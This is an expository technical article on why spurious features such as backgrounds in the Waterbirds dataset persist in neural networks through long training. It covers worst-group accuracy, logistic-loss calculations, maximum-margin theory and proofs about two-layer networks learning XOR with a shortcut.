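# Why spurious features persist through long training, and what a network's representations can reveal about it

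## What it means for a spurious feature to persist

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the correct label in a model's training data but not in general. Neural networks often learn such features and keep them through long training, even when the data also contain a feature that predicts the label everywhere. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying this problem. Each image shows a bird cut out of its original photograph and pasted onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds.

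In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. The background therefore predicts the label well in training but not at all in testing, so it is the spurious feature. The bird's appearance is the core feature because it determines the label wherever the model is used. Many authors use "shortcut" to mean much the same thing as "spurious feature".

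Crossing bird with background gives four groups. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same benchmark, lists their sizes in the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The majority share, p, is the fraction of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Here it is 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95%. The other 240 images, a fraction 1 − p, are the minority.

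Many papers write λ for p or for 1 − p. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses λ for the share of examples in which the two features agree, so λ = p. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses it for the share in which they disagree, so λ = 1 − p and a small λ means a strong correlation. Sagawa and colleagues use λ for an unrelated quantity, the strength of a penalty on large weights. Only p appears below.

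A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right and every minority image wrong. Average accuracy hides this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), its test accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. After 300 epochs, it was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Long training greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it. By that point the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified 40% of the test images from its worst group.

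Versions of the problem were known long before Waterbirds, under names such as dataset bias. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) reviewed them together in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which gave the field much of its vocabulary. Their examples include a classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital from a metal token in its X-rays. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on fresh data of the same kind but fails when conditions change. Only a test on data of a different kind, such as the evenly split Waterbirds test set, can therefore expose a shortcut.

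Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to the architecture, the data, the loss function and the optimiser. They remark that the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. This explains how a network acquires a shortcut, but it helps less with why some networks keep the shortcut after learning the core feature.

### Training, margins and representations

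Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how bad the model's answer is on one example. Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the average loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Every example counts equally, so at p = 0.95 the minority makes up one-twentieth of the terms in the average.

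Take a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a network that outputs a single score f(x) whose sign is its answer. The margin is m = y·f(x). It is positive when the answer is right, and large when the network is confidently right. The logistic loss, the standard choice, is

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

The loss is about 5 at m = −5, 0.69 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5. It never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it further. The size of the slope, 1/(1 + e^m), sets how strongly an example affects the weights. It is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.007 at m = 5, so confidently correct examples contribute almost nothing to further training. For confidently wrong examples, it is close to its maximum of 1.

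A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers called activations. This vector is the network's representation of the input at that layer. The last layer of a classifier is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the final representation by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. It is therefore natural to think of the network as two parts, one that extracts features and one that weights them.

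Gradient training also tends to learn simple predictive features before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from a 2020 demonstration of this bias by Shah and colleagues. They joined a handwritten 0 to an image of a car for one class and a handwritten 1 to an image of a truck for the other, so that either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle half did not affect their predictions. The result was the same with larger networks, regularisation and ensembles.

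What counts as "simple" is less settled. One proposal is that networks learn differences in class averages first, then correlations between inputs, and only later finer statistical structure. *Position* (2026), which reviews that work, allows for another possibility, that networks favour whatever patterns occur disproportionately often and that natural data happen to be full of simple ones. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). In the paper's synthetic data, networks relied more on a sufficiently available shortcut than on a core feature that predicted the label better. In images, making the shortcut object larger was enough to have this effect. Backgrounds are large, which may partly explain why networks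 rely on them in Waterbirds.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a learner favours the rule that gives the shortest total description of the rule itself and the labels it fails to predict well. With few examples, the simple rule (water means waterbird) gives the shorter total. With enough examples, its accumulated errors add more length than a more complex rule about birds would, and the learner should switch. Networks trained on coloured, watermarked digits changed features as the theory predicted. However, the theory ties the switch to the number of examples, not to the length of training on a fixed set. It also predicts which rule the learner will use, but not what happens to the other one.

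The same gap appears in work on learning speed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that an idealised network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training, and infers that the spurious feature's effect will be evident throughout. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the core feature could later catch up and make the spurious feature redundant.

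### Three things that can persist

"The network kept the shortcut" can mean that the output still depends on the spurious feature, that the last layer still gives it weight, or that the representation still contains it. Below, reliance means that the output depends on the feature, and presence means that the feature can be read from the representation. Reliance and presence require different tests.

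To test whether a network relies on a feature, one changes the feature and checks whether the output changes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with their own version of Waterbirds at p = 0.95. Their network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on images with plain grey backgrounds, so it had learned to recognise the birds, and the backgrounds were interfering. Blanking out a feature can have side effects, though. In a related experiment with digits, Kirichenko and colleagues point out that an empty region may itself resemble one of the classes. One can also intervene inside the network. An interchange intervention, for example, replaces part of one input's representation with the same part computed from another input.

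To test whether a feature is present in a representation, researchers freeze the representation and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the feature from it. The test does not use the network's original output.

A toy network shows how much these can differ. Let c be +1 or −1 depending on the bird, and let s be +1 or −1 depending on the background. The label always equals c, and it equals s in a fraction p of the training images. The final representation is two numbers, and the last layer has two weights.

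| Representation | Last-layer weights | Score | Margin on majority | Margin on minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c, s) | (3, 0) | 3c | 3 | 3 |
| (c, s) | (3, 1) | 3c + s | 4 | 2 |
| (c, s) | (1, 3) | c + 3s | 4 | −2 |
| (c + s, s) | (3, −3) | 3c | 3 | 3 |

With weights (3, 0), a probe would recover the background perfectly, but the classifier doesn't rely on it, because changing the background never changes the score. With weights (3, 1), the score depends on the background, but never enough to flip an answer, so the dependence doesn't show up in worst-group accuracy, which is 100%. The shortcut causes errors only with weights (1, 3).

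In the last row, the background has a large weight in the last layer, but the output does not depend on the background because that weight cancels the background's contribution to the other number. Setting the weight to zero would make the output depend on the background. The score would become 3c + 3s, which is 0 on every minority image. A last-layer weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the rest of the representation carries.

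The background is already in the pixels, so a network's representation may contain it even if the network has learned nothing about it. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, of two equally predictive image features, networks usually come to favour the one that was easier to read from their representations before training. A successful probe on a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training put the feature there, and weaker evidence that the output uses it. To separate use from presence, Qiu and colleagues report both how closely the network's answers track the spurious feature and how closely a newly fitted last layer can track it.

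### The puzzle

Qiu and colleagues build artificial data in which the core feature determines every label, and even at p = 0.99 their networks eventually learn that feature perfectly. The spurious feature then adds no information about the label, and on minority examples it pushes the score the wrong way. Yet when p is high, further training does not wear it down. It can still be read from the representation, and the last-layer weights attached to it hold steady. LaBonte and Muthukumar likewise find, in simulations with a different artificial task, that the network can learn the core feature without fully forgetting the spurious one.

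Some formal definitions rule this case out. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) counts a feature as spurious only if, during training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. Persistence is not very puzzling under that condition, because using the feature improves predictions on the training distribution. The puzzle arises under the broader definition, which requires only that the feature predict the label in training. Waterbirds is an imperfect example of a dataset where the core feature fully determines the label. Researchers have produced a version with corrected labels, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes among its tests, so the bird does not determine every label in the original.

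The literature offers five candidate reasons why more training does not remove the shortcut:

- The loss still rewards it: as long as the margin from the core feature is finite, a little weight on the spurious feature lowers the average loss.
- Gradients fade: as margins grow, examples pull less on the weights, and training slows almost to a halt before it has undone the shortcut.
- Separate neurons hold it: one set of neurons learns the spurious feature and another the core feature, so progress in the second set leaves the first largely as it was.
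- The network memorises the exceptions: it fits the few minority examples through details peculiar to each, after which little training error remains to count against the shortcut.
- It is a harmless leftover: the representation still contains the feature, but the output does not use it, and so the loss gives training no reason to erase it.

Several of these explanations could be true of the same network, though they do not all concern the same kind of persistence. Memorised exceptions would explain why a network keeps making mistakes on new minority images, as in Waterbirds, whereas a harmless leftover could explain only what a probe finds.

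## Proofs about the loss: why the spurious weight does not fall to zero

We can use calculus alone to test the first of the five candidate reasons, that the loss still rewards a spurious feature after the network has learned the core one. In a simple model from Qiu and colleagues, the network's score is the sum of two parts, one depending only on the core feature and one only on the spurious feature, and the size of each part does not vary across inputs. Here c is the size of the core part and s the size of the spurious part, whereas in the toy network above these letters stood for the features themselves. That network's weights (3, 1) correspond to c = 3 and s = 1.

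On a majority example both parts favour the correct label, so the margin is c + s. On a minority example the spurious part counts against the correct label, so the margin is c − s. With the sigmoid function φ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the logistic loss is −log φ(m), and its average over the two groups is

L = −p log φ(c + s) − (1 − p) log φ(c − s).

Hold c fixed. The slope of the loss with respect to s is

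dL/ds = −p/(1 + e^(c+s)) + (1 − p)/(1 + e^(c−s)).

At s = 0 this equals −(2p − 1)/(1 + e^c), which is negative for every finite c when p > 1/2. So a network that gives the spurious feature no weight can lower its loss by adding some, however well it has learned the core feature.

The best value of s is the one at which the slope is zero:

p/(1 + e^(c+s)) = (1 − p)/(1 + e^(c−s)).

The left side is the total pull of the majority examples, which raises s, and the right side is the total pull of the minority examples, which lowers it. When c = 0, each minority example pulls e^s times as hard as a majority example. The two sides therefore balance when e^s = p/(1 − p), which gives s = log(p/(1 − p)). When c is large, the 1s in the denominators no longer matter and each minority example pulls e^(2s) times as hard. Now the balance is at e^(2s) = p/(1 − p), so s = ½ log(p/(1 − p)). This is half the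 earlier value, and c has dropped out altogether. In between, writing u = e^s turns the condition into a quadratic, (1 − p)e^c·u² − (2p − 1)u − p·e^c = 0. For p = 0.9 it gives:

| Core part c | Best spurious part s | Majority margin | Minority margin | s/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | −2.20 | – |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.57 | −0.57 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3.28 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 6.11 | 3.89 | 0.22 |
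| 10 | 1.10 | 11.10 | 8.90 | 0.11 |
| no limit | 1.10 | no limit | no limit | 0 |

Qiu and colleagues mistakenly write that s tends to 0 as c tends to infinity. In fact, s tends to 1.10, and s/c tends to 0. They use the claim only to describe an ideal that real training never reaches, and they argue that the spurious feature persists because training is finite. The correction strengthens their conclusion, since the spurious part would keep a positive size even in the ideal.

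The gain from s is proportionally large but tiny in absolute terms. At c = 5, the average loss is about 0.0067 without the spurious part and 0.0040 with the best value of s. The reduction stays near 40% as c grows, but the loss is already close to zero.

The table also shows that this form of persistence need not cause mistakes. The minority margin becomes positive once c exceeds ½ log((3p − 1)/(1 − p)), which is 1.42 for p = 0.9 and 1.81 for p = 0.95, the value for Waterbirds. Beyond that point the model behaves like the toy network with weights (3, 1), which relies on the shortcut but never changes an answer because of it. This form of persistence alone therefore cannot explain the errors that a network still makes on Waterbirds after long training.

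### A constant weight with a shrinking share

A well-known theorem about linear classifiers seems to contradict the table. Doubling every weight doubles every margin without changing any answer, so margins can be compared only between weight vectors of the same length (norm). The maximum-margin classifier is the weight vector of length 1 whose smallest margin on the training set is as large as possible. Up to scale, it is also the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

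Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some linear classifier gets every training example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss, with small enough steps, turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to make up nearly all of the remaining loss, so further steps mostly raise those margins.

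Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked whether this process would ignore a spurious feature in a task where ignoring it should be easy. They define "easy" by five constraints, each of which excludes a less interesting reason for failure:

- The core features determine the label everywhere. If they were noisy, the best predictor on the training data would use the background as well.
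- The core features have the same distribution in training and in testing, so the test does not contain harder birds.
- Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the core features.
- The spurious feature takes only two values, +B and −B. With many weak cues instead of one, the sum of the cues could predict every training label and leave no minority at all.
- The input lists the core and spurious features side by side. If one input number mixed the two, a classifier could not use its core content without the spurious content.

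In the simplest such task, each example has one core feature, equal to the label y, and one spurious feature, equal to yB with probability p and −yB otherwise. Every example is therefore one of four points, the corners of a rectangle. If B = 1 and the weights on the two features are c and s, the margins are again c + s and c − s. The smaller margin is c − |s|, which is largest for a weight vector of fixed length when s = 0. The maximum-margin classifier depends only on which points occur, not on how often, so it ignores the spurious feature at every p below 1.

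Yet this is the two-score model, in which the best s never falls below ½ log(p/(1 − p)). Both results hold because the theorem describes only the direction of the weight vector. As c grows without limit and s settles at a nonzero constant, that direction approaches the direction of the core feature alone.

Nagarajan and colleagues solve this case exactly for the exponential loss e^(−m), which is close to the logistic loss when margins are large. Starting from zero weights and taking infinitely small steps, they find

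c + s = log(1 + 2pt) and c − s = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t),

where t is training time (roughly, the step size multiplied by the number of steps). Each group's margin grows independently of the other's. At p = 0.9, the minority margin at time t equals the majority margin at time t/9, and this lag never closes. Half the gap between the margins is s, which rises from zero towards ½ log(p/(1 − p)) and never comes down. The appendix that derives this drops the factor ½ when it states the limit, but it drops the same factor from c, so its bounds on the ratio survive.

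These formulas imply that the dilution is slow. At t = 1,000, c is 6.4, s is 1.10 and the ratio s/c is 0.17. At t = 1,000,000 the ratio is still 0.08, and it does not reach 0.01 until t is about 10^48.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this failure a statistical skew, and they prove a general version of it. Take any dataset that meets the five constraints and in which the core features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority. Then the ratio of the spurious part of the score to the core part lies, up to constants, between

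log[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))]/log t and log[p/(1 − p)]/log t.

Both bounds are zero at p = ½, and the upper bound grows without limit as p approaches 1. Earlier work had shown that convergence to the maximum-margin direction could be as slow as 1/log t, but the dependence on p is new. At p = 1 the data contain no counterexamples, so the argument changes. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proves that the maximum-margin classifier then gives weight to every shortcut that the training data never contradict, so even unlimited training would not make these shortcuts' influence negligible.

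### What fading gradients do and do not explain

Nagarajan and colleagues explain the statistical skew as an early mistake that training is too slow to correct. All examples start with about the same loss, so the first steps increase the spurious weight in proportion to (2p − 1)B. Gradients then shrink as margins grow, so later steps would take exponentially long to undo this increase. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* analyzes a model with separate core and spurious parts and shows that the spurious part grows faster at first when the same early quantity, its feature strength times (2p − 1), exceeds the strength of the core feature. At p = 0.95, the background would need to be only about 11% stronger than the bird.

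This explanation needs amending for the four-point task. There, the net gradient on s is zero once s reaches ½ log(p/(1 − p)), so s stays at that positive value and further training does not remove it. The fading gradients instead slow the growth of c. An example's gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−c), so each extra unit of c takes about 2.7 times as much training as the one before, and halving the spurious feature's share of the score means roughly squaring the training time.

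If training starts from a classifier that has learned only the spurious feature, with c = 0 and s = 2.20, solving the equations that Nagarajan and colleagues give for the logistic loss shows the minority margin turning positive at about t = 15 and s falling to 1.25 by t = 100 and 1.12 by t = 1,000. The excess above the limit of 1.10 shrinks fairly quickly, so slow gradients are a poor explanation for why the spurious weight persists.

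Misclassified examples further limit how much fading gradients can explain. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) analyses a network that classifies by the spurious rule as its scores grow. The gradients from the correctly classified majority examples vanish, while the minority examples keep producing strong gradients and come to dominate each batch's gradient. A shortcut that still causes training errors therefore faces strong gradients against it. Fading gradients protect the shortcut only after those errors have gone, either because the network has learned the core feature or because it has memorised the exceptions.

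The result also does not depend on infinitely small steps. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classification with steps so large that the weights at first overshoot and swing from side to side. It splits the weight vector into a part along the maximum-margin direction and a part perpendicular to it, which in the four-point task would be s. The swings push the weights along the maximum-margin direction to where the loss surface is flatter, so the swings eventually die down. The direction of the weights still converges, but a perpendicular part can remain at any finite time, and for some arrangements of the data the large steps amplify it.

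To test the effect of statistical skew on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed data with unequal group sizes but no other difference between the groups. They took 30,000 handwritten digits, labeled as 0–4 or 5–9, and made two copies of each, adding a spurious channel that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images formed the balanced control set. For the skewed set, they duplicated the images whose extra channel agreed with the label until these outnumbered the rest by 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000. Duplicates add no new points, so the maximum-margin classifier is the same for both sets, and any difference between the trained networks must come from the proportions.

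Nagarajan and colleagues found that a fully connected network trained on the skewed set was less robust when they changed the spurious channel at test time. They found the same with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after adding coloured lines to the images. The skewed digit set was also 5.5 times larger, so a network trained for the same number of passes would have taken more steps. By the theory, extra steps dilute the shortcut, so this difference should have worked against the result. The control was imperfect, because on CIFAR-10 even the network trained on balanced data was somewhat sensitive to the lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect causes specific to how networks learn representations.

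The proofs suggest two remedies. Oversampling the minority until p = ½ makes the best s zero at every c, but it requires group labels. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, doesn't require them, and it brings a linear classifier close to the maximum-margin direction in polynomial instead of exponential time. However, it doesn't reduce s all the way to zero. The penalty keeps c finite and has zero slope at s = 0, so the first calculation in this section still applies, and a small positive s still lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty.

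### When the maximum-margin classifier itself uses the shortcut

In the four-point task, enough training would make the spurious feature's share of the score arbitrarily small. The other failure Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the geometric skew, would persist even with unlimited training. They found it by replacing the single core number with something closer to real data. They passed the digits through 50,000 random features, enough to make the two classes linearly separable, and attached a spurious number of ±100, about a tenth of the length of the core vector. They fitted the maximum-margin classifier and tested it with the correlation completely reversed. Its accuracy fell steadily as they raised p from 0.5 to 1.

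The explanation depends on how long a weight vector must be to fit a dataset. Let W_all be the length of the shortest weight vector that uses only core features and gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Let W_min be the corresponding length for the minority examples alone. On the digits and on CIFAR-10, the required length grows with the number of examples, so W_min is much smaller than W_all when the minority is small. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth but did not prove it, and they suspect it occurs because larger samples contain more rare, difficult cases.

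Suppose B = 1. One way to give every example a margin of 1 is to use only core features, which takes weights of length W_all. Another is to give the spurious feature a weight of 1, which is enough by itself for the majority. That weight gives the minority examples a margin of −1, so the core weights must add 2 to bring them to 1. The core weights then have length 2W_min, twice what fitting the minority would take without the shortcut, and the total length is √(1 + 4W_min²).

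If W_all is 10 and W_min is 1, the shortcut solution has length 2.24 and the core-only solution has length 10. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest solution, so it has to use the shortcut to some degree. Roughly, this happens whenever fitting the minority takes less than half the weight length that fitting the full dataset takes.

The theorem makes this quantitative. With r = W_min/W_all, the spurious weight of the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

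1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1.

The proof supports a tighter lower bound, close to 1 − 2r when W_all is large. The smallest margin here is 1, and reversing the spurious feature lowers a margin by 2s. So when r is close to 0 and s is close to 1, reversal changes a margin of 1 to about −1. When the groups are equally hard to fit, r is 1 and, by the upper bound, s must be zero.

Nagarajan and colleagues also showed the effect on a table of personal data used to estimate obesity. They sampled it so that one feature, use of public transport, agreed with the label in 581 examples and disagreed in 10. The maximum-margin classifier then scored 99.5% on test examples where the feature agreed and 57.2% where it disagreed. When trained on the original data, where transport and the label are almost unrelated, the classifier gave that feature a share of its weight about one-fifteenth as large.

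Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, proved a related result that does not require the core features to be complicated. In their task, one input number is the label itself, so it alone is enough to classify every example correctly. Another is a shortcut multiplied by a factor B, and the rest are random noise. They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples, with p = 0.9 and B = 10. After 50,000 epochs, the training loss was around 10^(−9), but accuracy on test data with p = 0.1 was still below 40%. The model classified about 90% of the test examples correctly where the shortcut agreed with the label, and about 30% where it did not.

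The noise makes this possible because each minority example has its own random pattern, and the model can add up these patterns, signed by their labels, to form its noise weights. With d inputs, this raises the margin of each minority training example by an amount proportional to d. On majority examples the same weights produce only random fluctuations, which grow as √d. The model can therefore use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that with enough noise inputs, a large enough B and a small enough minority, the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This can happen even with fewer weights than training examples. In this version, the two candidate reasons, a loss that favours the shortcut and a network that memorises the exceptions, are parts of one mechanism, and the classifier does make errors on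 new minority examples.

The factor B matters because a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to produce the same margin. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) generalises this argument by rewriting the maximum-margin problem in coordinates where every direction in the data has the same variance. In these coordinates, the problem penalises weight on directions that originally varied little, so it favours high-variance features, whether they are core or spurious.

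Puli and colleagues' remedy is to encourage equal margins across training examples. A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, whereas any use of the shortcut makes the majority and minority margins differ. They prove that in their task, with fewer input dimensions than examples, a linear classifier with equal margins on all training examples must put zero weight on both the shortcut and the noise. They then trained networks with losses that start to rise again once a margin passes a threshold. These losses reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks, which is evidence that the logistic loss contributes to shortcut learning in nonlinear networks too, because it keeps falling as margins grow.

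It is not the only cause, however. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear neural networks with the neural tangent kernel, which describes training as fitting a fixed set of patterns, each learned at its own speed. When the training data fall into clusters of unequal size, the shortcut corresponds to the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns fastest. Because the data vary within each cluster, these patterns still have a large influence on the output after training. The network still preferred the shortcut when Lim and colleagues controlled the margin, so equalising margins does not fully solve the problem. They found similar behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network and a ResNet-18.

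### The gap between linear classifiers and networks

Most of these proofs describe a classifier that assigns weights to features it is given. In the four-point task, one of those features is a number equal to the label, and the geometric argument uses a fixed set of 50,000 features. A network has to construct its features, and may do so badly, late or not at all. Linear theory can predict how fast a classifier will increase its weight on the core feature, but not how long a network will take to build that feature, or whether learning the spurious feature first slows it down. The maximum margin also does not apply directly to networks. Nagarajan and colleagues had to replace it with the distance of a network's weights from their initial values, and they present the geometric argument for networks as intuition, not as a theorem.

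In these linear models, the weight on a feature also measures how much the model relies on it, because each feature has its own input. Weight and reliance can differ in a network whose final representation mixes the features, as in the last row of the toy network's table. The two-score model avoids this problem by assuming that the score splits cleanly into a core part and a spurious part. Qiu and colleagues base that assumption on what they saw in trained networks, and also assume that the spurious part stays at its best value while the core part grows. They do not prove that training leads to either condition. LaBonte and Muthukumar close part of this gap with a proof that follows a two-layer ReLU network as it learns features from the start of training.

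## Proofs about small neural networks: how an early spurious feature holds back the core one

Several proofs about two-layer networks show how much learning a shortcut early slows down learning the core feature, and whether the neurons that encode the shortcut can still learn anything else.

### A simple shortcut and a harder rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar study inputs made of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label y is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two. It is +1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 when they match, so y = −x₁x₂, and the core feature is the product x₁x₂. The spurious feature is the third number, x₃, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random noise.

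A network can use x₃ with a single weight. The core feature is harder to use, because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone carries any information about the label, and no weighted sum of the two classifies all four combinations correctly.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each computes a weighted sum w·x of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive; otherwise the neuron is inactive and outputs zero. The output layer multiplies each neuron's value by an output weight a and averages the results. Four neurons are enough for XOR, because the label equals (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)/2 and each absolute value takes two ReLUs.

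Training starts from small random weights and adjusts both layers, using the logistic loss and a fresh batch of examples at every step. Because examples are not reused, the network cannot memorise exceptions, so this set-up rules out one of the five candidate reasons for persistence.

### How the shortcut takes over

LaBonte and Muthukumar split each neuron's weights into a core part (the combination of x₁ and x₂ that suits the sign of its output weight), a spurious weight on x₃, and the rest. They then follow the size of each part through training.

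The spurious weights first take the signs that help on majority examples. A neuron with a positive output weight raises the score whenever it is active, which helps on majority examples with x₃ = +1, so its weight on x₃ should be positive. About half the neurons start with the wrong sign. Their weights on x₃ are only about 1/√d of the length of the neuron's weight vector, so the gradient pushes them through zero in roughly √(log d/d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate.

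The spurious weight then grows exponentially. While all scores are near zero, every example has the same slope, and each step adds about η(p − ½)a to the spurious weight. A larger spurious weight makes the output weight a grow, which in turn speeds up the spurious weight's growth. The core part also grows exponentially, but it gets a much smaller push at the start, because it changes only through inputs for which the rest of the neuron's sum is so close to zero that x₁ and x₂ decide whether the neuron is active. Ignoring logarithms, this gives the spurious weight a head start of about √d, which is 10 for d = 100 and 100 for d = 10,000. After about log log d/η more steps, the network outputs x₃ on nearly every input.

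For most of the remaining training, the margin is about +γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples, where γ is an average of the squared spurious weights. The spurious weight now grows at the rate p − φ(γ), where φ is again the sigmoid function, so its growth slows as γ rises. The core part almost stops growing, both because majority examples have large margins and so contribute little gradient, and because the spurious weight is so large that x₁ and x₂ rarely decide whether a neuron is active. Both effects strengthen exponentially with the square of the spurious weight.

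### The theorem and its limits

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about log(d)/η steps, accuracy on the majority is at least 1 − d^(−C) and accuracy on the minority is at most d^(−C), for a large constant C. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy tends to 0, so the network gets nearly every minority example wrong.

The choice of log(d)/η steps matters because Margalit Glasgow had proved that the same kind of network learns XOR in about that many steps when the data contain no shortcut. The shortcut therefore makes the network fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. To match Glasgow's step count exactly, the proof needs very small initial weights and batches that may grow as a higher power of d. With larger initial weights and ordinary batches, it covers fewer steps, by a factor of log log d.

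The theorem does not cover what happens after that, so it proves a delay but not a permanent failure. It also requires the minority share, 1 − p, to shrink faster than 1/log d. This condition comes from the last stage, where the proof requires the spurious weight to keep growing until γ is about log log d. The weight grows only while 1 − φ(γ), which is roughly e^(−γ), exceeds the minority share, and at γ = log log d, e^(−γ) is 1/log d.

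This condition can't be checked on a single dataset, because it describes a sequence of problems with ever more inputs. Still, 1/log d shrinks slowly. For a million inputs it is 0.07, not far above the 5% minority in Waterbirds. The analysis of the earlier stages holds for a fixed p, without this condition.

### How much the shortcut slows the core feature

A simpler calculation by Qiu and colleagues helps explain what happens at a fixed p. In their artificial data, each feature is a parity, the product of several ±1 inputs, and the core parity involves more inputs than the spurious one. XOR is, up to sign, a parity of two inputs.

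They first compute the gradient at the start of training for a favourable set of neurons. The pull towards the inputs of a parity, relative to irrelevant inputs, shrinks by a factor of about √n for each input added to the parity, where n is the total number of inputs. The pull is also proportional to p − ½ for the spurious parity and to ½ for the core parity. If the core parity has k more inputs than the spurious one, the spurious pull is therefore stronger by a factor of about (2p − 1)·n^(k/2). With n = 100, a core parity of four inputs, a spurious parity of two and p = 0.9, the factor is about 80.

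A simplified training scheme takes one gradient step on the hidden layer and then trains only the output weights. It learns the spurious parity from this gap, and the trained network is close to the best predictor that ignores the core feature. That predictor's score has size log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 at p = 0.9. The two-score model gives the same value when the core part is zero.

At that score, the slope of the loss is 1 − p on a majority example and p on a minority example. The majority makes up a fraction p of the data and the minority a fraction 1 − p, so each group has a total weight of p(1 − p) in the gradient. The rest of the network therefore trains as if the two groups were the same size. In balanced data the shortcut does not predict the label, so the remaining gradient does not push other neurons to learn it again and instead points towards the core feature.

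But that gradient is weaker than it would be without a spurious correlation. It totals 2p(1 − p) instead of ½. The ratio is 4p(1 − p), which is 0.36 at p = 0.9, 0.19 at p = 0.95 and 0.04 at p = 0.99.

Qiu and colleagues derive this factor for the moment when the shortcut is at its best value and the rest of the network still outputs almost nothing. Their formula for later stages compares networks whose core parts are equally large. As the core part grows, the ratio in that formula rises towards 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.6 at p = 0.9 and 0.2 at p = 0.99, so the slowdown eases but doesn't disappear.

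### When the core feature overtakes the shortcut

When p is fixed, the growth rate p − φ(γ) in the XOR task reaches zero at γ = log(p/(1 − p)), and the spurious weight stops growing. Minority examples keep producing gradients, so the core feature may catch up.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with d = 100, ten hidden neurons and batches of 5,000, several neurons pick up core weight at around step 500 if the minority share is large enough. The spurious weights rise, then fall, but do not return to zero. Neurons with large core weights have small spurious weights and vice versa, and the group of core neurons grows with the minority share. In runs with 50 neurons, the average minority margin starts negative and becomes positive, and the network eventually classifies both groups perfectly. The spurious feature then causes no errors, but it remains in the network's weights and the output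 may still partly rely on it.

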